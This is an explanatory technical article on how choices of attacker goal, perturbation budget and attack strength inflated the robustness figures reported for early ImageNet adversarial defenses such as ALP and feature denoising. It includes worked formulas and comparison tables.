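# How threat model choices inflated robustness claims for early ImageNet defenses

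## What a robustness claim on ImageNet states

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. The standard version has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, which range from broad categories to single dog breeds. The usual test is a separate validation set of 50,000 images. The score, top-1 accuracy, is the share of images for which the model's first guess is the right label. A model's score on unaltered images is its clean accuracy, which was around 76% to 79% for standard networks of the late 2010s.

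An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it. The change is usually so small that a person would still see the same thing. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) shows a photograph of a digital clock that a standard network labels "space heater" after a change of at most 16 brightness levels per pixel. Random noise of that size does far less harm than a change that an attacker computes, which can reduce accuracy to almost zero. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), an attack that changed each pixel value by at most 2 levels out of 255 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 76.0% to 0.036%, which is 18 images out of 50,000.

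Between 2016 and 2019, several groups published defenses, which are ways of building or training a classifier so that it stays accurate on images altered by an attacker. Each group reported a headline percentage for its defense. Most of these percentages are not comparable, because each depends on what kind of attacker the group assumed and how hard it tried to attack its own defense as that attacker would. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that dates from 2020, now gives evaluators a common minimum test. Before that, each group put together its own set of attacks.

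### The pixel budget

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a different picture, so a defense has to specify a limit. The usual limit on ImageNet is the L-infinity budget, written ε, which is the most that any single pixel value may change. Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and most papers write the budget as a fraction of that scale. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) explains that a budget of 4/255 lets every pixel value change independently by up to 4 units in either direction.

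If a pixel has the value 120, an attacker limited to 4/255 can set it anywhere from 116 to 124, which is nine whole-number values. At 16/255 the range is 104 to 136, or 33 values. At this larger limit, a pixel at 250 has a smaller range because values cannot exceed 255. In a colour image each pixel has three values (red, green and blue), and the limit applies to each of them.

The budget does not limit how many pixels change. The attacker can move all of them at once, each in whichever direction does the most damage, and this is how changes too small to notice one by one add up to a wrong label. (Some papers write ε = 16 or 16/256 for what others call 16/255. The difference is too small to matter.)

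### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Write $f(x)$ for the class that the model outputs on image $x$, $y$ for the true label and $\delta$ for the attacker's change. The robust accuracy at budget ε is then

$$R(\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

The term in brackets is 1 if the model correctly classifies every version of the image allowed by the budget, and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is the average of this term over the images. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the unchanged image ($\delta=0$) is always allowed. It also cannot rise as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

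Nobody can compute this number exactly for a network of realistic size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, holds 150,528 colour values. At 4/255 each value has nine options, so the number of permitted images has more than 143,000 digits. Random sampling, which works well for estimating averages, does not help much in finding the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

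So testers run an attack, a procedure that searches the permitted images for a bad one and returns its best candidate, $\delta_A(x)$. What they report is

$$\hat R_A(\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta_A(x))=y\}\big]\;\ge\;R(\epsilon).$$

The inequality holds because a minimum over all permitted changes cannot be larger than the value at one of them. When the attack succeeds on an image, it produces a permitted version that the model gets wrong, which proves that the model is not robust on that image. When the attack fails, either no such version exists or the search missed it, and the test counts the image as robust in both cases. Every measured value is therefore an upper bound on the true one, apart from sampling error in the choice of test images. A weak or badly tuned attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

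Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy if the tester counts an image as correct only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose that two attacks each fool the model on 40% of the images. Accuracy is 60% under either attack alone, but if they succeed on entirely different images, the model classifies only 20% correctly under both, and 20% is the better estimate. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way.

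Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but in 2019 the bounds proven for ImageNet were weak. Shafahi and colleagues cite a certified robust accuracy of 12% at a budget they put at roughly 2/255. Nearly every headline number from these years is an upper bound, reported without a proven lower bound.

### One step and many steps

The attacks themselves mostly use the model's own gradient. A network gives each class a score, and a loss function $L$ turns the scores into one number that is large when the correct class does badly. The gradient of $L$ with respect to the image tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, computes this gradient once, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel value by the whole budget in the harmful direction:

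$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

At 4/255, the pixel at 120 becomes 124 or 116, or stays at 120 in the rare case of a zero gradient. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class $t$ uses the loss for $t$ instead of $y$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

If the loss were linear across the whole budget, FGSM would find the worst permitted image in one step. In real networks the loss curves, so the direction that looked worst at the original image may no longer be a strong one once every pixel has moved 16 units. Carlini and colleagues note that FGSM was introduced to show how linear neural networks are, not as a strong test, and they warn against using it as the only attack.

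Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, credit the form that became standard to a 2017 paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues. It goes like this:

1. Start at a random point inside the budget, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
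3. Move each pixel value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Project: pull any value that has left the range from $x-\epsilon$ to $x+\epsilon$ back to the nearest end of it, and do the same for the 0–255 scale.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as the tester can afford.

In the earlier example of a pixel at 120, suppose the budget is 4/255, the step size is 1/255, and the random start puts the pixel at 122. Three upward steps take it to 123, 124, and then 125, which the projection returns to 124. By now the other pixels have moved too, so the gradient at this one may have changed sign, in which case the next step takes it down to 123. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it cannot reverse direction in this way.

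The random start matters because the loss can curve irregularly near the original image, and a small jump moves the search out of that region. Testers can also restart PGD from several random points and count an image as broken if any run breaks it. This takes more computing time because every step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network.

A weak search for adversarial examples can make a model look more robust than it is, even when the model has no defense. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ordinary Inception v3 network with a perturbation budget of 16/255. A single step towards the class the model rated least likely left it with 29.5% accuracy. Taking 20 steps of 1/255 each, with the same target and budget, left it with 0.7%.

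### Training against an attack

Most of the defenses from this period build on adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images that the training program generates as it goes. Formally it is a min-max problem. With θ for the model's weights,

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum is the trainer's search for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, for each batch of images, the program runs $K$ PGD steps against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images.

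Adversarial training with $K$ PGD steps per batch takes roughly $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, which was already computationally demanding on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues used 30 steps per batch and needed 128 GPUs for about 52 hours to train one of their baseline networks. These demands help explain why earlier groups trained with a single step.

But using an attack that takes little compute in the inner problem brings back the difficulty from testing and makes it worse, because the model now adapts to the attack. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a model trained against one-step attacks can lower its training loss without becoming robust. Its loss surface can instead curve so sharply around each image that the gradient no longer leads to adversarial examples, even though they still exist. This is called gradient masking.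 If the tester then uses the attack from training, the model scores well because the attack fails to find those examples.

Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM images and found that it classified 87.0% of FGSM test images correctly at 16/255, compared with 76.6% of clean images. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so 87.0% cannot be the true value. They explained that FGSM uses the true label to compute the change, and that a one-step change is regular enough for the network to learn to recover the label from it. They called this label leaking and advised testing with one-step attacks that don't use the true label, as they did for their own headline result.

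### The claim and the test

A threat model describes the goal and knowledge of the attacker that a defense is meant to withstand, and the changes that attacker is allowed to make. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defense, arguing that without one nobody can say what would refute a robustness claim.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. A random-target attack tries to make the model output one wrong class chosen at random. Several ImageNet groups used random targets to avoid counting mix-ups between near-identical dog breeds.

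The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has everything including the weights, to black-box, where the attacker has much less. Black-box attacks in early ImageNet work usually compute the altered image on another network and rely on it also fooling the defended one. Resisting white-box attackers implies resisting black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. Tramèr and colleagues nonetheless defended black-box security as a reasonable and more tractable aim for systems in use, and their position has some merit if the weights stay private. Carlini and colleagues, however, say a designer should always assume the attacker knows the method of defense.

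A budget and a way of measuring it define the permitted change. Nobody in this literature seems to think real attackers respect an L-infinity limit. Kannan and colleagues call the L-infinity setting a simplified task that suits benchmarks. Carlini and colleagues give a better argument for using it. They argue that a model that cannot withstand even small per-pixel changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, though a model that withstands them may still fail.

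The tester also chooses the attack's number of steps, number of restarts, step size and loss, and how many images to run it on. None of these choices appears in the definition of $R(\epsilon)$. Going from 4/255 to 16/255 changes the quantity being measured, whereas going from 10 steps to 2,000 gives a better estimate of the same quantity. The choice of loss also affects only the estimate. Qin and colleagues, for instance, had their attack maximize the gap between the raw scores of a wrong class and the right one, because they found that this drove accuracy lower than the usual training loss did. A weak search can only overestimate $R(\epsilon)$, while a small sample of images can produce an error in either direction.

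If two robust accuracy figures concern the same model, images and threat model, the lower one is closer to the truth and replaces the higher. If the threat models differ, neither figure can be used to correct the other, however careful both tests were. Someone who breaks a defense outside its stated threat model has therefore learned something useful about it but has not refuted its robustness claim.

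### Six claims from 2016 to 2019

Kurakin et al. used adversarial training with one-step attacks. Ensemble adversarial training (Tramèr et al.) adds adversarial images generated against other, fixed networks, so that the model being trained cannot weaken the attack. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP; Kannan et al.) penalises differences between the model's outputs for the clean and attacked versions of an image, but its reported robustness did not hold under a longer attack. Feature denoising (Xie et al.) puts filtering blocks inside an adversarially trained network. Free adversarial training (Shafahi et al.) saves time by using one backward pass to update both the weights and the attack. Local linearity regularization (Qin et al.) penalises curvature in the loss within the budget, so that two attack steps per batch are enough at 4/255.

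| Defense | Goal | Budget | Attack steps | Images | Headline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training, November 2016 | least likely class | 16/255 | 1 | 50,000 (validation set) | 73.9% |
| Ensemble adversarial training, May 2017 | any wrong class, black-box | 16/256 | 1 or several, transferred from other networks | 10,000, random | 73.0% |
| ALP, March 2018 | random or least likely class | 16/255 | up to 10 | validation set | 27.9% |
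| Feature denoising, December 2018 | random target | 16/255 | 10 | 50,000 (validation set) | 55.7% |
| | | | 2,000 | | 42.6% |
| Free adversarial training, April 2019 | any wrong class | 2/255 | up to 100 | validation set | 40% (best model 43.4%) |
| Local linearity regularization, July 2019 | any wrong class | 4/255 | 200, with 20 restarts | first 1,000 | 47% |

All the attacks in the table are white-box except those on ensemble adversarial training. Its 73.0% is 100% minus 27.0%, the highest error rate Tramèr and colleagues found among their transferred attacks. They also stated that the model does not resist white-box attacks with many steps. Kurakin and colleagues reported the 73.9% and, in the same paper, an accuracy of 1.5% under the many-step version of the same attack.

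## Random target class or any wrong class

The three white-box headline figures from 2016 to 2018 (for one-step adversarial training, ALP and feature denoising) all came from attacks that aimed at one particular wrong class. But robust accuracy counts any wrong class as a failure. It is harder for an attacker to produce one particular wrong class than any wrong class, so a test with a fixed target tends to give the model a higher score. The feature denoising network kept 42.6% accuracy under an attack with random targets, but only 7.5% when another group attacked it without a target.

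The groups that used targets had a decent reason for it, though.

### The sled dog problem

The reason comes from an earlier paper, *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. An attack that only lowers the score of the correct class does not control which wrong class replaces it. On ImageNet the replacement may easily be a similar class, and the paper's example is one breed of sled dog mistaken for another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, gives the example of Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, which are separate ImageNet classes. Many people would confuse the two in an unaltered photograph, so an attack that swaps them has not achieved much.

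Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio therefore aimed their attack at a specific wrong class. Their iterative least-likely class method finds the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the unaltered image, then changes the image in small steps to raise that probability. For a well-trained network, this class usually has nothing to do with the picture, so a successful attack might make the network label a dog as an airplane. This is harder than causing any misclassification, but it suited their aim of showing how much damage an attack could do.

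In their later paper on large-scale adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues added a technical reason to target the least likely class or a random class: one-step attacks of these two kinds avoid label leaking. Of the several one-step attacks they compared for training, these two gave the best results, and networks trained on them also resisted the other one-step attacks.

By 2018 the argument had moved from attacks to the testing of defenses. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a large machine learning conference. They found that seven relied on a kind of gradient masking, and defeated six of those completely and one partially. Kannan and colleagues cite this paper for the view that accuracy under targeted attacks is much more meaningful on ImageNet than accuracy under untargeted ones,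 because the dataset has many similar dog breeds. All eight types of attack in their test suite for ALP were targeted, four at random classes and four at the least likely class, and their 27.9% is the lowest accuracy that any of these produced. Xie and colleagues then adopted the common protocol of random targets to test feature denoising.

The argument for random targets is strong. If the husky and malamute classes were merged, the same network with the same weights would score higher against untargeted attacks, because confusing the two breeds would no longer count as an error. An untargeted score on ImageNet therefore depends partly on how finely the dataset divides dogs into classes. A random target is nearly always unrelated to the picture, so a network that predicts it has made a serious mistake.

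### Stronger for the attacker, weaker for the defender

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) replied in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, explaining where the advice stopped applying. Athalye was also the first author of the paper that Kannan and colleagues had cited for that advice.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the recommendation to use targets when evaluating attacks on ImageNet, but they deny that it extends to showing that a defense is secure or to adversarial training. They argue that an attacker who can make a model classify a husky as an airplane can also make it misclassify the husky, so success with a chosen target is the stronger result for an attack. Robustness to random targets is a weaker result for a defense, because a model that resists labeling the husky an airplane may still label it a malamute or some other wrong class.

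An attacker who wants a banned picture to pass a filter needs any label except the right one, which is the untargeted goal. If the attacker instead wants a system to see one specific object, only that object's label will do, and the random-target success rate is a reasonable average over the labels such an attacker might want. That rate would be a fair measure for a defense whose stated threat model is an attacker with a specific label in mind. ALP came with roughly that kind of claim, and Engstrom and colleagues evaluated it on those terms. They counted ALP as broken because it failed against random targets, and ran an untargeted attack only for completeness. The resulting percentage is misleading when a reader takes it for robust accuracy in the ordinary, untargeted sense.

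### What a targeted attack measures

Take an image $x$ with true label $y$, and a target $t$ drawn at random from the 999 wrong classes. The attack searches the budget for a change that makes the model output $t$, and returns its best candidate $\delta_t$. The tester can then count two different things:

$$A=\Pr\big[f(x+\delta_t)=y\big],\qquad S=\Pr\big[f(x+\delta_t)=t\big].$$

Here $A$ is the accuracy under the random-target attack and $S$ is the targeted success rate, the share of images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Together with the true robust accuracy $R(\epsilon)$ they always fall in the same order:

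$$R(\epsilon)\;\le\;A\;\le\;1-S.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because $A$, like any accuracy measured under attack, is an upper bound on $R(\epsilon)$. The right-hand inequality holds because the model cannot output both $y$ and $t$, so $A+S$ is at most 1. The remaining $1-A-S$ is the share of images that the model assigns to a third class. If the attack aims for "airplane" and the model outputs "malamute", the image counts as an error in $A$ but as a success for the defender in $1-S$.

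The quantity $1-S$ also gives the model credit for images it gets wrong without any attack, so it is not a measure of accuracy. If a network has 65% clean accuracy and the attack changes nothing, $A$ is 65%. The attack "succeeds" only when one of the network's ordinary mistakes matches the random target. This happens for 1/999 of the remaining 35%, or about 0.04% of images, so $1-S$ is above 99.9% even though the network mislabels 35% of the images.

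The numbers can differ widely. As a toy case, suppose that on every image the attacker can reach exactly 5 of the 999 wrong classes, say the most similar breeds.

- An untargeted attacker always succeeds, so $R(\epsilon)$ is 0%.
- A random target is one of the five reachable classes in 5/999 of cases, or 0.5%. Even a perfect search cannot do better, so $1-S$ is 99.5%.
- $A$ depends on what happens when the target is out of reach. If the failed push leaves the label alone, $A$ is also 99.5%. If it tips the image into one of the five neighbours half the time, $A$ is about 49.7%.

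The toy numbers are plausible. Qin and colleagues measured a targeted success rate of 0.5% at 4/255 on an adversarially trained network, while an untargeted attack reduced the network's accuracy to 39.7%.

More generally, let $K(x)$ be the number of wrong classes that an attacker can reach from image $x$ within the budget. Then

$$R(\epsilon)=\Pr[K=0],\qquad S_{\max}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[K]}{999},$$

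where $S_{\max}$ is the success rate of a perfect targeted attack. Robust accuracy depends only on whether $K$ is zero. The success rate depends on how large $K$ is on average. A defense that reduced $K$ from 500 to 5 on every image would make a big difference to an attacker who wants a specific label and none at all to an attacker who wants any error.

All this concerns the true value of $R(\epsilon)$. An untargeted test can still give a higher number than a targeted one, because the untargeted search may be bad. Kurakin and colleagues got their 1.5% accuracy at 16/255 from an attack toward the least likely class. An untargeted attack with the same budget and number of steps left the same network with 23.2%. An ordinary network showed the same pattern (0.7% and 25.9%). The untargeted figures are too high, since the targeted attack found permitted changes that made both networks misclassify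 almost every image.

The loss is the likely cause. This untargeted attack tried to raise the training loss for the true label. When a network is nearly certain of the right answer, that loss is almost flat around the image, so the attack has little gradient to follow. The loss for an unlikely target class is steep there. The top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true label is among the model's five highest-scoring classes) fits this explanation. Under the untargeted attack it was 26.8%, only 3.6 points above the top-1 accuracy. On most images, then, the attack seems either to have stalled near the start or to have pushed the true label out of the top five.

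### Feature denoising under both goals

The best evidence on how much the attacker's goal matters comes from two networks that Xie and colleagues trained and published, one with filtering blocks and one without. Both use ResNet-152, a standard 152-layer design. In their random-target test, they counted an image as correct if the network still gave the true label. Their figure is therefore $A$, the stricter of the two numbers a targeted attack can yield. After 2,000 attack steps, it was 42.6% with the filtering blocks and 39.2% without.

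Qin and colleagues attacked the same published networks at the same budget in 2019, on the first 1,000 images. They reported accuracy under an untargeted attack and the success rate under a random-target attack. They also included a network of their own that they had trained for 16/255 with local linearity regularization. The table sets their results beside those of Xie and colleagues, and adds the ALP model that Engstrom and colleagues tested. (This was the publicly released ALP model. Kannan and colleagues told them that the published figures came from other, unreleased ones.)

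| Model at 16/255 | Accuracy, any wrong class | Accuracy, random target | 100% minus targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP, released model | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-152 | 6.3% | 39.2% | 60.0% |
| Feature denoising ResNet-152 | 7.5% | 42.6% | 62.0% |
| Local linearity regularization | 6.1% | no figure | 56.2% |

Every complete row follows the predicted order. For ALP, the three numbers are nearly equal because the attack could make the network classify almost any image as almost any class, so the attacker's choice of class hardly matters. ALP's drop from the claimed 27.9% to 0.6% occurred under the same target rule, so the choice of goal cannot explain it. The goal matters a great deal for the two ResNet-152 networks, because an attacker can reach some wrong classes but not most of them. Random targets therefore overstate robustness most for the better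 defenses, which are the ones people want to compare.

The 35-point gap between 42.6% and 7.5% does not isolate the effect of the attacker's goal, because the two groups also differed in at least three other ways.

The evaluations used different images, and sampling can account for a point or two of the gap. A measured 7.5% on 1,000 images has a 95% margin of roughly 1.6 points either way. The first 1,000 images seem, if anything, slightly easier than the full 50,000, since feature denoising had 66.8% clean accuracy on them and 65.3% on the full set.

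The losses also differed. Xie and colleagues used a loss for the chosen target, while Qin and colleagues used the gap in raw scores between a wrong class and the right one. That wrong class stayed fixed for random targets, but in the untargeted attack it was whichever wrong class had the highest score at that point, so it could change during the attack.

The search settings are harder to compare. Xie and colleagues used 2,000 sign-based steps from one random starting point. Qin and colleagues used 200 steps from each of 20 starting points and reduced the step size after steps 100 and 150. They used the Adam optimizer, which scales each step by the recent history of the gradients. They report that Adam consistently gave a stronger attack than sign-based steps, so some of the gap may come from a better search. But Xie and colleagues' attack had gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, so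 the 42.6% was no longer falling quickly.

A rough calculation suggests that the search explains little of the gap. Qin and colleagues did not report accuracy under their random-target attack, but their other figures allow an estimate. The attack hit its target on 38.0% of images. Suppose it did so equally often on the 66.8% of images that the network classified correctly before the attack, and that the rest of those images kept their correct label. Accuracy would then be 62.0% of 66.8%, or 41.4%, which is close to the 42.6% that Xie and colleagues measured. For the network without filtering blocks, the same calculation gives 38.5%, against a measured 39.2%. The assumptions are crude. Images that the network already gets wrong are probably easier to move to the target class, which would make the true figure higher, and some images will have fallen into a third class, which would make it lower.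 Still, the two random-target attacks look about equally strong, and if so, most of the gap comes from the attack's goal.

The feature denoising network kept about two-thirds of its clean accuracy when the attacker had to force it to predict a randomly chosen class, and about one-ninth when any wrong class counted as a success.

The 38.0% success rate also weakens the sled dog argument. If a random target works 38% of the time, the attack can reach about 380 of the 999 wrong classes from the average image, and a perfect search would reach at least as many. That is too many to be explained by similar classes such as huskies and malamutes. At 16/255 an attacker could cause many serious errors on these networks, and their low untargeted accuracy was not mainly due to labels that separate very similar classes. The sled dog argument is stronger for models and budgets where the targeted success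 rate is close to zero but untargeted accuracy is still low, since the few classes within reach may then be near neighbours.

Feature denoising's lead over its baseline also shrinks when the attack is untargeted. The lead was 3.4 points on 50,000 images with random targets, but 1.2 points on 1,000 images without a target. That second lead amounts to 12 images, too few to establish that the denoising blocks helped at all against an untargeted attacker.

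### A benchmark that ran both

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) used one set of tools to test defenses against both targeted and untargeted attacks. They ran 15 attacks on 16 models, half of them for ImageNet, and tested each model even under threat models its makers had never claimed it could withstand. They said they were not trying to contradict earlier results. For ImageNet, they picked 1,000 validation images at random and gave each a target drawn uniformly from its 999 wrong classes.

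They published accuracy curves for each defense instead of a single number. For each image, they searched for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeded. Accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose smallest successful budget is larger. A second set of curves shows accuracy against the number of attack steps. They had seen defenses change rank along such curves. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a method called TRADES beat standard adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 (on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1) but lost to it at 0.15, a reversal that a comparison at a single budget would have missed.

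Three of the six early defenses in the comparison above are in the benchmark. These are their clean accuracies, which Dong and colleagues measured again on their own sample:

| Model | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 78.0% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 73.5% |
| ALP | 49.0% |
| Feature denoising | 64.3% |

Each accuracy curve starts at the value in this table and falls. The ALP model misclassifies half the images even without an attack, which a targeted success rate would not show.

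Under untargeted white-box attacks, Dong and colleagues found feature denoising clearly more robust than the seven other ImageNet models, including ALP and ensemble adversarial training. They credited this to its PGD-based adversarial training. Random targets therefore explain part of its score, but not its lead over earlier defenses. The benchmark is less useful for determining how inflated that score was, because it tabulates accuracies at a fixed budget for CIFAR-10 but presents the ImageNet results as curves. The benchmark's main many-step attack also took only 20 steps, started from the unaltered image and increased the usual training loss, much like the untargeted attack that had stalled for Kurakin and colleagues. The 7.5% from Qin and colleagues is probably a much tighter bound on the robust accuracy of feature denoising at 16/255.

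Attack success rates are not always directly comparable across papers because the denominators differ. Dong and colleagues compute the untargeted success rate over the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and the targeted success rate over all images. If a model's accuracy falls from 66.8% on clean images to 7.5% under an untargeted attack, the success rate is 92.5% over all images but about 89% by their definition. The untargeted success rate of 99.9% that Engstrom and colleagues report for ALP is 100% minus the accuracy.

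### Training on random targets too

Both Kannan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used targeted attacks during training as well as in the test. This changes what the model learns. The inner search of standard adversarial training maximizes the loss on the true label. With a target, the search solves a different problem,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,t),$$

and the trainer then adjusts the weights on whatever image comes out. Engstrom and colleagues object that this image is no longer an approximation of the worst case, so the training departs from the min-max problem that justified it.

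Training with random target classes may rarely produce the worst-case attack. ImageNet has about 1,280 training images per class, and Xie and colleagues trained for 110 passes over the data, replacing every image with an attacked version. That makes around 141,000 attacked huskies. If the program draws targets evenly from the 999 wrong classes, it pushes about 141 of them, or one in a thousand, toward "malamute". An untargeted attack would presumably push a large share of them there, because that is the easiest way to raise the loss.

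Training against random targets still gives some protection against nearby classes, because every perturbation toward a target also moves the image away from its true class, and some perturbations toward distant classes pass through nearby ones. But a random-target test after this training uses the kind of attack the model was trained on and rarely targets the nearby classes it was trained on least, so both choices favour the defense.

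It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the training. Engstrom and colleagues made a conceptual objection and did not train two models that differed only in whether training used targeted attacks. The local linearity model of Qin and colleagues offers a partial check, because it was trained with the loss on the true label and no targets. At 16/255 it shows the same pattern as the ResNet-152 networks from Xie and colleagues, with 6.1% accuracy under the untargeted attack and a targeted success rate of 43.8%. So a model can look far better when tested with random targets even if it was not trained on them. But this is a single model with a different training method and a much lower clean accuracy (51.2%), and it cannot rule out that training on untargeted attacks would have helped feature denoising.

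### Other ways to handle similar classes

The sled dog problem is genuine, and a random target is only one response to it.

Top-5 accuracy is the oldest alternative. If an attack on a photo of a husky makes "malamute" the first guess and "husky" the second, the image still counts as correct. Kannan and colleagues reported 55.4% for ALP on this measure, about twice the top-1 figure of 27.9%. However, the husky photo would also count as correct if the first guess were "airplane", which is a much more serious error. The attacks behind these figures tried to put one wrong class on top, whereas an attacker trying to lower top-5 accuracy would try to rank five wrong classes above the right one. A top-5 figure from an attack with a different aim is therefore a looser upper bound on robust accuracy than the top-1 figure beside it.

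Merging similar classes deals with the complaint more directly. Let $g$ assign each class to a group, with husky and malamute in the same one. The tester then counts an image as correct if the output stays in the right group:

$$R_g(\epsilon)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\{g(f(x+\delta))=g(y)\}\Big].$$

Counting only errors outside the true class's group still measures the worst case over all permitted images and all errors that the tester has not declared harmless in advance. The attack should then aim for the best class outside the group instead of wasting steps on classes inside it. However, someone has to draw up the groups, and the score depends on how broad they are. Results from papers with different groupings would not be comparable, though each paper could publish its grouping along with the ordinary untargeted score.

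The least likely class guarantees an unrelated target without any random draw, which also makes the test easier to repeat. As a test of a defense it has the same weakness as a random target, and usually more of it, because the class that the model considers least likely will tend to be among the hardest to reach. A high accuracy under this attack therefore means little. A low one is damning, and the 1.5% from Kurakin and colleagues is a good example, since their network failed against an attacker who had taken on nearly the hardest job available. (An attack could also try every wrong class in turn, but Qin and colleagues left that out on ImageNet because of the cost.)

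A simpler option is to report both untargeted accuracy and the success rate of random-target attacks. Qin and colleagues did this, using the same images and nearly the same attack settings. The untargeted accuracy is an upper bound on robust accuracy as defined, and the success rate measures how often an attacker could also choose the wrong label. Had the feature denoising paper printed both, readers in December 2018 would have seen that the network offered real resistance to attackers who wanted a specific label, but very little to those who would accept any wrong one. By mid-2019 the new headline figures were for untargeted attacks, though at smaller budgets.

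## Perturbation budgets of 16/255 and 4/255

The headline figures for ALP and feature denoising used a perturbation budget of 16/255, while those that followed in 2019 used only 2/255 or 4/255. A given model's robust accuracy never rises with the budget, so the larger budget makes the older claims look bolder and cannot by itself have inflated them.

It misled because of what came with it. A reader who knows that 16/255 is a generous allowance will take 42.6% at that budget as a sign of a tough model. But the attack behind that number had to reach a random class, which took back most of what the larger budget gave the attacker. Write $A(\epsilon)$ for accuracy under a random-target attack. For any single model,

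$$R(16/255)\le R(4/255)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(16/255)\le A(16/255),$$

but nothing in the definitions says whether $A(16/255)$ is larger or smaller than $R(4/255)$. A claim with a large budget and an easy goal for the defender has no fixed rank against one with a small budget and a hard goal. Somebody has to measure both.

### Where 16/255 came from

In the 2016 paper on large-scale adversarial training, 16/255 was the top of a range of training budgets. Kurakin and colleagues drew a new budget for each attacked training image from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, ignoring the sign and cutting the distribution off at 16. About half of those images therefore got a budget of roughly 5 or less. They varied the budget because a network trained at one fixed budget became robust only at that budget. This is odd because a model that resists every change of up to 16 levels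 must also resist every change of up to 4. It suggests that the network had learned to recognise the output of one particular attack, which would fit the label leaking the paper also reports.

They tested adversarially trained networks at four budgets, with attacks toward the least likely class:

| Attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
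| Many steps | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Under the one-step attack the network looks equally robust at every budget, so it cost nothing to claim 16/255 instead of 2/255. Accuracy even rises between 2/255 and 8/255, which true robust accuracy cannot do. The one-step attack moves each pixel value by the full budget, so at 8/255 it never tries the smaller changes that had worked at 2/255. Carlini and colleagues later turned this into a basic check: if the success rate ever falls as the budget grows, the attack is probably flawed. The many-step row passes the check, and there the budget matters a great deal. (Even the 29.1% is probably too high, because the number of steps grew with the budget and the attack took only two or three of them at 2/255.)

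In 2017 Google Brain ran a public contest at NIPS, a large machine learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) explains that a defense that survives its designers' own attacks may still fall to one they did not anticipate, so the organizers wanted independent teams on both sides. Teams submitted attacks and defenses, and the organizers ran every attack's images through every defense. The final round used 5,000 new photographs that fit ImageNet's classes.

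The contest also used a range of budgets, with the organizers choosing a value from 4 to 16, according to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), a paper by the team that won both attack tracks. The team's winning targeted attack used one group of source networks for budgets below 8 and another for larger ones. According to *CAAD 2018* (2018), which sets out the same rule, the size limit was meant to keep the changes visually imperceptible. The contest also limited computing time to 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images.

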